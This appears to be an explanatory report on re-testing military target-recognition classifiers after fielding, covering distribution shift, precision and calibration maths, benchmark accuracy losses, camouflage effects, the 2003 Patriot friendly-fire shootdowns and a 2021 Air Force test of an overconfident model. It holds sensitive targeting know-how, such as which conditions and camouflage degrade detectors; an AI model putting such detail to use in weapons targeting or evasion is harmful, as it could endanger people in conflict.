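# Testing military AI after it is fielded: what is practised, and why re-examination is rare

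## How a classifier that passed its tests can become unreliable in use

Automatic target recognition uses software to find and identify military objects in sensor data, such as a tank in a drone's video, a launcher in a radar image, or a mine in a sonar scan. Engineers have worked on it for about fifty years. Older programs compared sensor images with stored templates. Most current ones are neural networks, which learn decision rules from large sets of labelled examples.

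Armed forces usually test classifiers before issuing them, but the results hold only for the test conditions. The error rate can change, even if nobody alters the software, when units fit a new camera, a front moves from farmland into a city, snow falls, or the enemy hangs netting over its vehicles. It is hard to establish whether armed forces then measure the error rate again, because much of the evidence is classified. Open research and arithmetic can still show how a classifier that passed its tests can go wrong and how much work it takes to detect the problem.

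### What the model outputs, and who acts on it

The core of such a system is a classifier, a model that assigns an input to a category. For example, it might label part of an image "tank" or "truck". Detection usually comes first. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a review of target recognition in radar images, describes detection as picking out the regions of a large image that may hold a target, and classification as naming the object in each region. An operator then typically sees a box drawn on the image, a label, and a confidence score, which is an estimate between 0 and 1 of how likely the label is to be right.

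In an autonomous weapon, the classifier's output can lead directly to an attack. Many systems only advise a person, such as an analyst who watches boxes appear over a video feed or a targeting officer who works through a list of candidates. The National Academies' *Definitions and Perspectives* (2023), a chapter of a study for the US Air Force, describes the Pentagon's focus until then as AI that augments people.

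An analyst can catch some errors by rejecting labels that look implausible. But if the detector misses a vehicle, no box appears on the screen, so she has nothing to question. She may also accept a wrong label that looks plausible, and it can then affect later decisions. The National Academies chapter *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023; DAF stands for Department of the Air Force) gives the example of a model that mislabels an object absent from its training data, after which the label informs a targeting decision.

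### Testing before fielding, and the work that follows

Initial testing in the United States has two phases. Developmental testing takes place while engineers are still building the system, and checks whether it meets its technical specification and the contract. In operational testing, representative troops use the system in conditions as close as possible to combat, to show whether they can do the mission with it. A system that fails operational testing goes back to developmental testing. A system that passes can go to units, and often years later it reaches full operational capability, a formal milestone that, according to the National Academies, completes its testing.

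The committee behind that account thought the procedure had worked well for most Air Force weapons for seventy years but fails for AI. It was certain that fielded models would meet conditions absent from their training data. The Pentagon's developmental-test office takes a similar view in the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*. Engineers test an ordinary system at a number of points and interpolate between them. No known theory justifies this for neural networks, whose outputs can change sharply after a small change in the input. The office therefore calls comprehensive testing unrealistic and asks for testing "that continues even after fielding".

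Much of the work done after fielding isn't testing. Monitoring, for example, means collecting signals from a system in use, such as how many objects it flags per hour, the spread of its confidence scores, and whether incoming images resemble the training images. These signals can warn of a problem, but they can't show whether a label was right. Checking that requires comparing outputs with ground truth, meaning independent knowledge of what the objects were. Ongoing validation means repeating this comparison while the system is in use. A revalidation is a single comparison that ends in a decision to keep, restrict, correct or withdraw the system.

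Updating a model generally means retraining it on newer data, which produces a new model that nobody has tested yet. The National Academies committee wanted each retrained version evaluated under the old conditions as well as the new ones. Chandrasekaran, Cody and colleagues (2023) explain in *Test & Evaluation Best Practices for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* that a revised model with a better overall score may still get cases wrong that its predecessor got right. Their literature review also found that software that monitors incoming data for changes tends to raise many false alarms. They also warn about stale test data. A force could test its model on the same old images every year and get the same good score without learning how well the model works in current conditions.

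### The figures in a test report, and how they move

Sensitivity, which machine-learning papers call recall, is the share of real targets that the system flags. The false-positive rate is the share of non-targets that it wrongly flags. Precision is the share of flagged objects that really are targets, and it is the figure that matters most to the person looking at an alarm. It also depends on something that isn't a property of the model at all, namely how common targets are. If $s$ is sensitivity, $f$ the false-positive rate and $\pi$ the share of objects that are targets, then

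$$\text{precision} = \frac{s\pi}{s\pi + f(1-\pi)}.$$

Take a model with 90% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate, and let 10,000 objects pass in front of the sensor.

| | One object in 10 is a target | One object in 100 is a target |
|---|---|---|
| Targets present | 1,000 | 100 |
| Targets flagged | 900 | 90 |
| Non-targets present | 9,000 | 9,900 |
| Non-targets flagged | 90 | 99 |
| Precision | 900 / 990 = 91% | 90 / 189 = 48% |
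| Accuracy over all objects | 98.1% | 98.9% |

The model is the same in both columns. In the right-hand column, only about half of the alarms are real, but an officer who remembers the initial test would expect nine in ten to be. Accuracy over all objects rises slightly because there are more non-targets, which the model handles well, so a force that tracked only accuracy would see an improvement.

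The example is realistic. Test planners have good reason to include many targets, because they can't estimate sensitivity from a handful, while a drone over an inhabited area may pass hundreds of civilian vehicles for every military one. The example may also understate the problem, because it holds sensitivity and the false-positive rate fixed, and a change of place may well worsen both.

Confidence scores can go wrong in the same way. A model is calibrated when its scores agree with its actual accuracy. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of object detection across changing conditions, gives the plain version: predictions with a score of 0.8 are correct about 80% of the time. Formally, as in *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025), perfect calibration requires

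$$P(\hat{y} = y \mid \hat{p} = p) = p \quad \text{for all } p \in [0,1],$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the model's label, $y$ the true one and $\hat{p}$ the score. Nobody can check this for every possible score, so testers sort the outputs into $M$ bins by score and compare the average score in each bin with the share of correct labels there. The usual summary is the expected calibration error:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

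Here $|B_m|$ is the number of outputs in bin $m$, $n$ is the total number of outputs, $\text{acc}$ is the share correct in the bin and $\text{conf}$ is the bin's average score. In an invented example, a model labels 100 vehicles. Sixty labels have scores averaging 0.95, and 42 of them (70%) are right. The other 40 have scores averaging 0.65, and 24 of them (60%) are right. The error is 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.17, so on average the scores overstate accuracy by 17 points. Overconfidence about tanks can cancel underconfidence about trucks in the same bin, so some testers compute the error separately for each class.

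If the model attached a score of 0.91 to every alarm in the table, those scores would be almost perfectly calibrated in the left-hand column and much too high in the right-hand one, although each target looks exactly as it did before.

Calibration can also get worse under changed conditions even where accuracy partly holds up, as in work by Ovadia and colleagues cited in *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026). According to *Generalization Under Scrutiny*, scores can be too high or too low, and the error can differ between classes and between large and small objects. For a unit that acts only on alarms above a fixed score, say 0.9, this means the share of correct labels above that score drifts. Engineers can correct the scores, but they generally need labelled examples from the new conditions.

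### New angles, new ground, camouflage

Rarer targets are one form of distribution shift, which is a difference between the data used to train or test a model and the data it receives in use. The images themselves can also change. Fang, Jeon and colleagues (2025) list differences that degrade vehicle detection from the air, including those in environment, urban layout, road networks, types of vehicle, and the resolution, lighting and angle of the image. Their paper, *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision*, has co-authors from the US Army's research laboratory.

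Armed forces publish little about how much accuracy their fielded models lose this way, so the best published measurements come from research benchmarks. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), the largest benchmark for ground vehicles in radar images, covers 40 types of civilian vehicle. Its images come from synthetic aperture radar, which works at night and through cloud. The researchers trained ten recognition methods under one set of conditions and tested them under another.

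| Change between training and test | Best accuracy among the ten methods |
|---|---|
| None (random split of one collection) | 96.4% |
| Different radar frequency band | 89.2% |
| Different polarisation of the radar signal | 84.6% |
| Radar looks down more steeply (from 15° to 30°, 45° and 60°) | 43.1% |
| Open ground to city, factory and woodland | 33.6% |
| Vehicle seen from other sides than in training | 29.0% |

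A new frequency band reduced accuracy fairly little. New ground or a new viewing angle reduced it by more than half, and a drone crew can cause either change by flying somewhere else or at another height. The best method also varied with the conditions. The top method in matched conditions fell from 96.4% to 19.5% on new ground, while the method that did best on new ground had scored 89.1% in matched conditions. *SULAND v2* (2026), a benchmark for spotting landmines from drones and ground robots, also shows rankings changing between familiar and unfamiliar conditions. A buyer who picks the model with the best initial score may therefore get one that is less accurate than its competitors in new conditions.

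The ground can matter even when the vehicle is the same, because a classifier may have learned to recognise the vehicle partly by its surroundings. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle*, blacked out the vehicle in each image and measured how well a network did on the rest. On MSTAR, a set of radar images of ten military vehicles that researchers have used as a benchmark for more than 25 years, a modern network scored 99.1% on whole images and 73.3% with the vehicle blacked out, where guessing would give 10%. The network had learned patterns in the background clutter that revealed each vehicle's class. The paper is a single-author preprint, but its MSTAR result repeats a finding that other researchers first published in 2004 and 2005.

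On *ATRNet-STAR*, the same reliance on the background helped in the scenes used for training but reduced accuracy in new ones. Accuracy was 96.8% in the training scenes and 22.8% in the new ones, where it rose to 30.8% when everything but the vehicle was blacked out. A test confined to the training scenes would have revealed the problem only if it included this blacked-out control.

Shaya also looked at gaps in the reference library, the stock of example images for each vehicle. Thirty vehicle types had examples at the viewing angle of the test, and ten had examples only at an angle 45° away. The network identified 9.0% of the images of those ten correctly and assigned 89.5% of them to one of the thirty types covered at the test angle. Accuracy on the thirty was 68.6%, so the system would have seemed fairly competent to a user. Shaya calls the wrong answers confident identifications, but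 their confidence is conjecture, because the published results count only which class the network chose and give no confidence scores. One remedy works without knowing the vehicle's true type. The crew knows the viewing angle, so the software can pass an image to an analyst whenever the nearest library example is too far from that angle.

An enemy can cause a shift on purpose, for example with camouflage. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), most of them at the Dutch defence research institute TNO, trained a detector on 360 photographs of uncamouflaged military vehicles in 15 classes. Its mean average precision, a score from 0 to 100 for both finding objects and naming them correctly, fell from 86.6 on uncamouflaged vehicles to 56.8 on camouflaged ones. It scored 54.1 on vehicles covered with foliage, 60.4 on those under netting,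 and 75.4 on those with multi-spectral covers, which alter a vehicle's surface but not its outline. Most of the photographs were close-ups in which a person can easily see the vehicle, but the detector had difficulty telling similar vehicles apart once branches or nets had broken up their shapes. The test set was small, with 303 images from the web, and it doesn't show how well the detector would work from the air.

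The same experiment shows why an update needs its own test. The team retrained the detector with pictures to which an image-editing model had added artificial camouflage. The best version's overall score on camouflaged vehicles rose to 69.9, but its score on multi-spectral covers fell to 70.9. With 69 images and three training runs, the drop may be noise, but a force that took the better overall score as proof that the new model was sound would miss a loss of this kind.

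*Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) points out that models trained on civilian data may do poorly on military vehicles from the start. Sometimes the images stay the same but the correct label changes. Chandrasekaran and colleagues call this concept drift, and note that an adversary may cause it deliberately. If an enemy starts hiding rocket tubes under the covers of ordinary lorries, a lorry looks the same from above but is less likely to be civilian.

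The benchmark figures may not carry over fully to fielded systems. They come from research models, and the *ATRNet-STAR* terrain test is deliberately harsh because it uses simple scenes for training and cluttered ones for testing. A model with more varied training data would presumably lose less accuracy, but nobody can tell how much less without testing it in the new conditions.

### What one check costs

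Suppose the initial test put accuracy at 90% and a commander wants to know whether it has dropped to 80%. The conventional settings are a two-sided test at the 5% level, which means a 5% risk of a false alarm if nothing has changed, and 80% power, which means a four-in-five chance of noticing the drop if it is real. With $p_0 = 0.90$ and $p_1 = 0.80$, the number of cases needed is

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_0 - p_1}\right)^2 = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.30 + 0.84 \times 0.40}{0.10}\right)^2 \approx 86.$$

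The number of verified cases needed rises from 86 to about 316 if the test must distinguish 90% from 85%. The cases must also be independent, and 86 frames of one parked tank provide little more evidence than a single case. Shaya kept to the benchmarks' official splits for this reason, since radar images of one vehicle from neighbouring angles are near-duplicates. The result covers only the conditions the cases came from. A force that wants separate answers for four kinds of terrain in two seasons needs eight samples of 86, or 688 cases.

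Estimating sensitivity takes even more work, because only real targets count towards it. If one object in a hundred is a target, a random sample needs about 8,600 objects to include 86 targets, and someone has to establish what each object was.

### Why ground truth is scarce in war

In peacetime, testers can pay to establish ground truth by placing known vehicles in known positions. Even so, *ATRNet-STAR*, which used this method, took eight people six months to collect the images and another sixteen about four months to label and check them. In war, the vehicles belong to the enemy or to civilians, and testers have no list of which vehicles are where.

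Armed forces re-examine most closely the objects they have attacked, but the attack has usually wrecked the evidence. They study the results of their strikes through battle damage assessments, which an article in Just Security, an online journal on law and national security, describes as iterative, fragmentary and dependent on whatever intelligence is available. Diehl and Sloan, in *Battle Damage Assessment*, attribute the difficulty to the growth of the battlefield, since a commander could once watch a whole engagement from where he stood. In the Second World War, Allied investigators could inspect bombed German factories only after ground troops had taken the area, sometimes years after the raid.

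Better sensors have not removed the problem. During the American strikes on Iran in 2026, The Washington Times (2026) reported that it was hard to work out what officials meant by "struck", "damaged" and "destroyed". A commentary in War on the Rocks disputed an 83% figure for the decline in Iran's drone threat. The figure measured a fall in observed launches, which can also happen when drones stay in their shelters.

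Even a thorough damage assessment does not test whether a classifier identified the target correctly. Under American doctrine, assessors examine the physical damage to the target, its loss of function, and the effect on the wider system it belongs to, but they assume that the object was the target. A burnt-out hull shows that the weapon hit, but it may be hard to tell from the air whether the hull was a launcher or a farm lorry.

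The verified cases are also a skewed sample. Where a person approves each strike, the force attacks only the objects that both the model and the person took for targets, so the model's more doubtful calls drop out before anyone checks them. Much of the raw data never reaches a tester. The National Academies committee pointed out that aircraft and sensors need a way to record usable data and send it back, and that forward units often lack the bandwidth.

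Follow-up also overlooks the targets that the system missed, because it starts from alarms. In the model from the earlier table, one object in ten is a target. If new netting cut the system's sensitivity from 90% to 50%, it would flag 500 of the 1,000 targets and, as before, 90 non-targets. Precision would fall from 91% to 85%. An officer who verified every alarm would see only this modest decline, and would need about 200 verified alarms to be reasonably sure of detecting it. To find the other 500 vehicles, someone would have to search the ground where the system had flagged nothing.

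## The Patriot missile system and the friendly aircraft shot down in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot, the US Army's main air-defence missile system, shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. This is the best-documented older case of automated target classification failing in service, largely because the aircraft were friendly. A friendly aircraft's own side knows where it was flying and holds an inquiry when it doesn't return, so ground truth is easier to obtain.

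Patriot's computer applied fixed rules, written by its engineers, to whatever the radar picked up. It did not use machine learning. The Army fielded the system in 1984 to shoot down aircraft, and from 1988 upgraded it to intercept short-range ballistic missiles as well.

### From radar track to launch

A Patriot battery has a radar, launchers and a control station, a cabin on a truck where two soldiers sit at screens. The radar follows an object, and the computer compares the record of its movement, called a track, with stored criteria. FlightGlobal's *Surface-to-air missile system investigated following 2 April loss of US Navy Hornet* lists these as speed, trajectory, altitude and the response to "identification friend or foe" (IFF), a coded radio signal that a friendly aircraft's transponder answers automatically. The computer then classifies the object as an aeroplane or helicopter, a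 ballistic missile, or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. According to MIT Technology Review, the crew sees the result as an icon on the screen.

The next step depends on the operating mode. John Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who has worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, describes the two modes in *Patriot Wars*. In semi-automatic mode, the system launches nothing until an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires at a threat unless an operator stops it, and the operator can still abort the missile in flight. A crew with time could open another display of the track's data, which showed whether the object was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft. It could also consult battalion headquarters, which coordinates several batteries.

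Engineers had adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s designed to intercept nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the sky is more crowded and tracks are easier to confuse, so the Army initially instructed crews not to use automatic mode. That changed in the Gulf War of 1991, when Patriot crews first faced ballistic missiles, which arrive too fast for a person to manage each step.

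### The incidents of March and April 2003

In the early hours of 23 March, local time, the Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They received no IFF response and fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry found many contributory factors, which the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises. The Patriot's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles covered types from all over the world and were so broad that an aircraft coming in to land could meet them. The board thought the Army should have narrowed them to the known threat from Iraq. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a power failure that triggered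 no warning in the cockpit. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach its battalion only by radio through a neighbouring battery.

The board of inquiry put the time the Patriot crew had to decide whether to fire at about a minute. The board believed that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives the decision time as under ten seconds, but the board's figure seems better founded because its members had witness statements from both countries.

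US Central Command gave a narrower explanation, attributing the misidentification to the failed transponder (*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'*, 2004). The British board agreed that a reply from the transponder would have prevented the launch, but it also blamed criteria under which one failed transponder was enough for a landing aircraft to be classified as a missile.

On 25 March, an American F-16 pilot was alerted that a radar was targeting him. He mistook it for an Iraqi missile site, fired, and hit a Patriot battery. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, counts this as the third friendly-fire incident involving Patriot, although here the pilot misidentified the target. According to a history by Benjamin Lambeth, quoted in Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile*, many allied pilots had come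 to regard Patriot as more dangerous to them than any Iraqi air-defence missile.

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second check before any launch, so they had batteries put their launchers on standby but leave the control system in automatic mode. On 2 April, a ballistic missile track appeared on screens near Karbala, and an officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready". According to Hawley, the officer only meant to prepare. In automatic mode, however, a ready launcher fires at once, and the missiles destroyed the F/A-18 flown by Lieutenant Nathan White.

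*Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) adds details from unnamed Army sources to whom Robert Riggs, a Dallas television reporter, spoke. He had travelled with the battery before the incident. The sources said that the screens showed a launch point in Iraq and a predicted impact on the battery itself, and that the missiles launched before anyone could check the track's speed. About a hundred miles to the south, another crew's screen began showing the second F/A-18 in the flight as a ballistic missile. That crew had more time, examined the data and held its fire despite an order to launch.

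Accounts differ on what the software got wrong. According to Central Command's summary, in a press report held by the AI Incident Database, the battery and its headquarters mistook the aircraft for a missile. Hawley writes that radar interference had produced a track where there was no object, and that the interceptor, which carries its own seeker, then found the F/A-18 nearby. Better classification criteria might fix a misidentification, but a false track is an error in detection, which comes before classification. Riggs reports that none of the battalion's data recorders were working, and the Defense Science Board found that there was often too little data to establish exact causes.

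The Defense Science Board considered Patriot a substantial success against Iraqi missiles, and attributed the friendly-fire losses partly to the large number of friendly flights. Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in 30 days, while Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles. With about 60 batteries deployed, there were millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare error was likely to happen.

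This is another case of rare targets leading to low precision. Patriot shot down only one friendly aircraft for every 20,500 sorties, but two of the American units' 11 engagements, or 18%, destroyed friendly aircraft. The symbols on the screens were probably far less reliable than the launches. Riggs mentions hundreds of false missile tracks. If there were only 200, fewer than one in twenty missile symbols was real, not counting Iraqi missiles that Patriot did not engage. This estimate is rough because the count of false tracks comes from a journalist.

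### What the Army already knew

Patriot had produced false targets in its first war, in 1991. The Department of Defense's study of that war, *False Alarms and False Targets*, refers to a "flurry" of them in the early days. Hawley recalls anecdotal reports from the same war of near misses with friendly aircraft when Patriot was in automatic mode.

Tests and exercises then repeatedly revealed a risk to friendly aircraft. According to CBS News' *The Patriot Flawed?*, a 1996 Pentagon report found "very high 'fratricide' levels" in the early 1990s ("fratricide" is the military term for killing one's own side). The military also confirmed problems with friendly fire in exercises in 1997, 2000 and 2002. In one, a battery with simulated missiles would have shot down a formation of four F-16s. Philip Coyle, who oversaw the Pentagon's tests of Patriot from 1994 to 2001, told CBS that the crews would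 have hit friendly aircraft if the missiles had been real.

These reports don't show how often the computer was at fault, because a simulated loss can also result from a failed IFF reply or a crew's mistake. Hawley, however, writes that a series of operational tests had shown that Patriot's automated engagement logic misclassified tracks. The Defense Science Board adds that the encrypted IFF mode had performed poorly in many training exercises. The Board was "puzzled" that this deficiency had never received enough support to be properly fixed.

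A warning also came just before the invasion, when a Patriot battery in Jordan had trouble with false missile tracks. An internal Army report that Riggs quotes found that nobody had told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait about these problems. Soldiers in Kuwait soon saw false tracks too, and one officer wrote daily reports about them for higher command.

### Why the warnings changed so little

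Hawley found that software upgrades did not fully correct the misclassification that the tests had revealed, and that information about the problem did not reach training or operating procedures. He is not certain whether users never heard of the problem or heard and did little about it. Developers kept looking for technical solutions. Testers assumed that operators would make up for the known classification errors, but never tested this assumption.

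Coyle's explanation was that the programme concentrated on hitting targets and gave less priority and money to preventing friendly fire. When test results reflected badly on crews, officials tended to set them aside as isolated training issues to fix later, and mostly never did. The programme manager had to submit a plan to correct any hardware fault, but the Army's independent evaluator believed he had no authority to demand such a plan from the commands responsible for training. Wider incentives not to re-examine fielded systems, covered in a later section, also played a part.

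The Army also trusted Patriot, which had seemed to perform brilliantly in 1991. Joseph Cirincione, who led a congressional investigation of its performance, told CBS that the best evidence supported only two to four interceptions out of 44. Hawley thinks the apparent success made the Army complacent. Crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system without question, and they practised set drills more than judgement. The Army also assigned inexperienced people to important posts. The British board and the Defense Science Board likewise found that crews were trained to trust the system.

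By his own account, Hawley had warned in 1992 against using automatic mode, in a paper that he didn't publish at the time and in conversations with developers that had no effect. He says that after the 2003 losses, a technical specialist on the Army's investigating team told him the paper had predicted everything. He also criticises the colleagues who assessed Patriot's human factors, because they kept using methods designed for manually operated weapons while the system became steadily more automatic. When his team reviewed some twenty years of these assessments, it found no discussion of whether operators could still effectively supervise the automation or had the training to do so.

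### Changes and tests after 2003

The Air Force, which controls Patriot units in operations, acted first. After the F/A-18 incident it took away the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence. Hawley reported similar restrictions still in place in 2017. These restrictions protect aircraft that the system misclassifies, but they don't make its classifications more accurate.

The Army's board of inquiry put much of the blame on training, and considered Patriot too lethal for crews with so little training. The board also recommended a reprimand for the officer who had not stopped the engagement of the F/A-18. Hawley thought the reprimand unwarranted, because the crews had done what the Army taught them.

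In 2004, the general in charge of the Army's air-defence centre asked Hawley's laboratory how the branch had got into this position. The team studied inquiry documents, interviewed staff and watched crews at work. It recommended that soldiers, not the automated system, make the final firing decisions, and that crews become much more expert. The Army later added oversight of firing decisions, included incidents like those of 2003 in its training, and taught crews to question the computer's classifications. Hawley thought the most important change was the Army's acceptance that the system could be wrong. But the Army did not make training much longer, and operators still moved to other jobs before they became proficient.

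The Army tested Patriot again around 2006, in an operational test of new software intended to correct many of the faults seen in Iraq. According to Hawley, whose team took part, simulated shootings of friendly aircraft were still "all-too-frequent", as were the conditions that lead to them, such as lost or wrongly combined tracks. The test crews were poorly prepared, which made it hard to separate faults in the software from faults in training. Hawley describes "enormous pressure" to support a conditional release of the software on the promise of later fixes. The formal request for release mostly ignored the human problems.

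DOT&E, the Pentagon office that oversees operational weapons testing and reports to Congress, wanted more realistic tests. It stated in its fiscal year 2005 report that testing a whole battalion required simulators that could present realistic numbers of targets, including friendly aircraft. A year later, it reported that the Army could not carry out a robust evaluation of this kind until it acquired a second simulator. DOT&E expected two to be available for a test in 2008. The shortage of simulators is the clearest official explanation for the limited re-testing.

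The office had also recommended tests during joint and coalition exercises with large numbers of different aircraft, which would have been closer to the conditions over Iraq. In its report for 2007, DOT&E still listed that recommendation as unresolved. It found that Patriot worked markedly better with other forces' systems than in the previous demonstration, which was in 2002, before the war.

Later tests covered much more than classification. In 2013, DOT&E described flight tests centred on interception, and DOT&E's *2023 Annual Report* describes a simulation of full-scale conflict that included Patriot's operators as well as missile, cyber and electronic attacks. Hawley wrote in 2017 that incidents like those of 2003 still occurred when the Army tested software upgrades, particularly when events departed from the script. So re-testing continued, at least when the system changed. No public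 document describes a regular check of how often Patriot misclassifies friendly aircraft, but one may exist, since the Pentagon classifies the detailed results of Patriot tests.

### How far the comparison with learned classifiers holds

Patriot's rules failed in the way that learned classifiers can, because the system was used in conditions its designers and testers had not prepared for. The Defense Science Board judged its largely automatic procedure suitable for heavy missile attacks but poorly suited to a sky full of friendly aircraft. A test at home might well have missed the false tracks. Soldiers told Riggs that they had never seen such tracks before they deployed to Kuwait, and the manufacturer's trainer there could not reproduce them for practice.

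The comparison also holds for the operators, because a crew that has learned to trust a missile symbol is in much the same position as an analyst who has learned to trust a label on a video. The analyst may have longer to think, but the case of the crew that spared the second F/A-18 shows that extra time helps only if someone uses it to check. The Patriot case provides no evidence about calibration, because the published accounts describe symbols without confidence scores.

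The comparison is weakest for finding and correcting the fault. The British board could examine the criteria for anti-radiation missiles and conclude that they were too broad. Before the war, a planner with those criteria and the published landing procedures could in principle have worked out on paper that a descending aircraft with no working transponder would meet the criteria. A neural network has no written list of criteria to examine, so to find a similar overlap, testers have to run it on many examples of friendly or civilian objects in the relevant conditions and count its mistakes.

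## An Air Force target-recognition test in which confidence and accuracy diverged

In late 2021, a US Air Force general described a test of this kind on an experimental target-recognition model. After the sensor data changed, the model was right about 25% of the time, but by his account it was confident that it was right 90% of the time.

### What Simpson reported

Major General Daniel Simpson, then the Air Force's assistant deputy chief of staff for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, described the test in remarks first reported in Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. Air & Space Forces Magazine's news digest of 13 December 2021, *Ukraine defense*, listed the story. In his account, the model began with images from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. It then had to work with a second sensor, which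 searched for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said the model "actually was accurate maybe about 25 percent of the time."

The sensor, the number of missiles and the viewing angle all changed at once, which seems like more than the "subtle" change Defense One described. The result doesn't show which of the three lowered accuracy.

Both figures come from Simpson's spoken remarks. The Air Force appears never to have published the model's name, its developer, the type of sensor, the number of test images, the accuracy under the first condition or the scores. It is also unclear what "accurate" means here. A model that found one missile in four could count as 25% accurate, and so could one that raised three false alarms for every real missile it detected.

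Later versions of the story filled some of these gaps without evidence. HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting* described the target as a surface-to-air missile. Military Times attributed the 25% figure to "real conditions", although Defense One describes an experiment.

The failure supports the case for re-testing a model when the sensor or viewing angle changes, but because it came to light in an experiment, it doesn't show whether fielded models get such tests. The Air Force was already using target recognition in operations that year. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI Algorithms Deployed in Kill Chain Target Recognition*, Secretary of the Air Force Frank Kendall said in September that the service had put AI into a "live operational kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it. No public source connects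 those algorithms with Simpson's. In 2023, the National Academies committee found that the Air Force still had no standard, repeatable process for testing and sustaining AI, though individual programmes may have re-tested their models.

### What the 90% refers to

Simpson said, "It was confident that it was right 90 percent of the time." The plainest reading is that the figure came from the model's own confidence scores. He is unlikely to have meant the developers' belief, since he distinguished the model from the people who built it when he added that this was not "the algorithm's fault" because "we fed it the wrong training data". UNDEF's *Problemas en reconocimiento de blancos por parte de la inteligencia artificial*, a summary from Argentina's defence university, gives 90% as the accuracy in good conditions. The model may well have been about that accurate at first, but Defense One doesn't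 report it.

The plain reading is still ambiguous. The scores may have averaged 0.9, or nine outputs in ten may have passed some threshold for "confident". Only the unpublished scores could settle it. If they did average 0.9, the expected calibration error was at least

$$|0.25 - 0.90| = 0.65,$$

because an average of absolute gaps can't be smaller than the overall gap. An analyst who expected one wrong label in ten would have received seven or eight.

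### Why a score can stay high when the image changes

Many classifiers compute their scores with a function called softmax. The last layer of the network produces a number $z_k$ for each class $k$, and softmax turns these numbers into scores that add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

In an invented example, a network gives a familiar image of a missile launcher 5 for "launcher", 2 for "lorry" and 1 for "bus". Softmax converts these numbers into a score of 0.94 for "launcher". Seen from overhead, the launcher shows fewer of the features the network relies on, and the numbers fall to 3, 0 and −1. The score is still 0.94, because softmax depends only on the differences between the numbers. A class can therefore score highly while fitting the image badly, if the others fit much worse. An unfamiliar object also gets one of the existing labels unless the engineers provided a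 class for "none of these".

A model's reliance on shortcuts can make this worse. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* links overconfidence to misleading cues in fine image detail, which a change of conditions also tends to alter most. Its remedy includes filtering out some of that detail during training.

Changed images don't always spoil the scores, however. Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, proved exactly when calibration carries over from old conditions $s$ to new conditions $t$. For every class $k$ and every set of scores $S$, the following must hold:

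$$\mathbb{E}_s[\,q_k(X) \mid S\,] = \mathbb{E}_t[\,q_k(X) \mid S\,].$$

Here $X$ is the image, and $q_k(X)$ is the probability that an object with that appearance belongs to class $k$. The proof assumes that this probability doesn't change. The condition means that images given a particular score must be as likely, on average, to show a launcher as images given that score before. A new battlefield could meet this condition even if every image looked different, but a force can't confirm that it does without learning what some of the objects were.

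### Research before and after Simpson's test

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss, Sun and Weinberger, 2017) found that the deep networks of the time were often overconfident even on images like those used to train them. A simple correction, temperature scaling, removed much of the mismatch between confidence and accuracy. In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues tested several methods on images with increasing amounts of blur, noise and other corruption. Calibration generally got worse as the corruption increased, even after temperature scaling on the original data.

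Studies of radar and satellite data have also found overconfident models. In *Investigation of Uncertainty of Deep Learning-based Object Classification on Radar Spectra* (2021), a radar classifier gave high confidence scores to wrong answers as well as right ones. *Explainable, Physics Aware, Trustworthy AI Paradigm Shift for Synthetic Aperture Radar* (2023) describes a network whose accuracy fell sharply on targets seen at angles very different from those in training, but which remained overconfident about some of them. *Lean Learning Beyond Clouds* (2026) compares models that classify each pixel of combined optical and radar images. The models tended to be overconfident where cloud hid the ground, although the paper's own method stayed close to calibrated.

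The closest published parallel to the drop in accuracy is an experiment by Shaya on radar images of 40 types of vehicle. A network trained on images taken at 15° above the horizontal scored 88.0% on held-out images from that angle and 22.4% on images from 60°. Across 14 combinations of training angles, accuracy depended mainly on how far the test angle was from the nearest training angle. It averaged 57% at a gap of 15°, 39% at 30° and 26% at 45°. The experiment doesn't include confidence scores, so it can't show whether confidence and accuracy diverged as Simpson described. The Air Force may also have used sensors other than radar.

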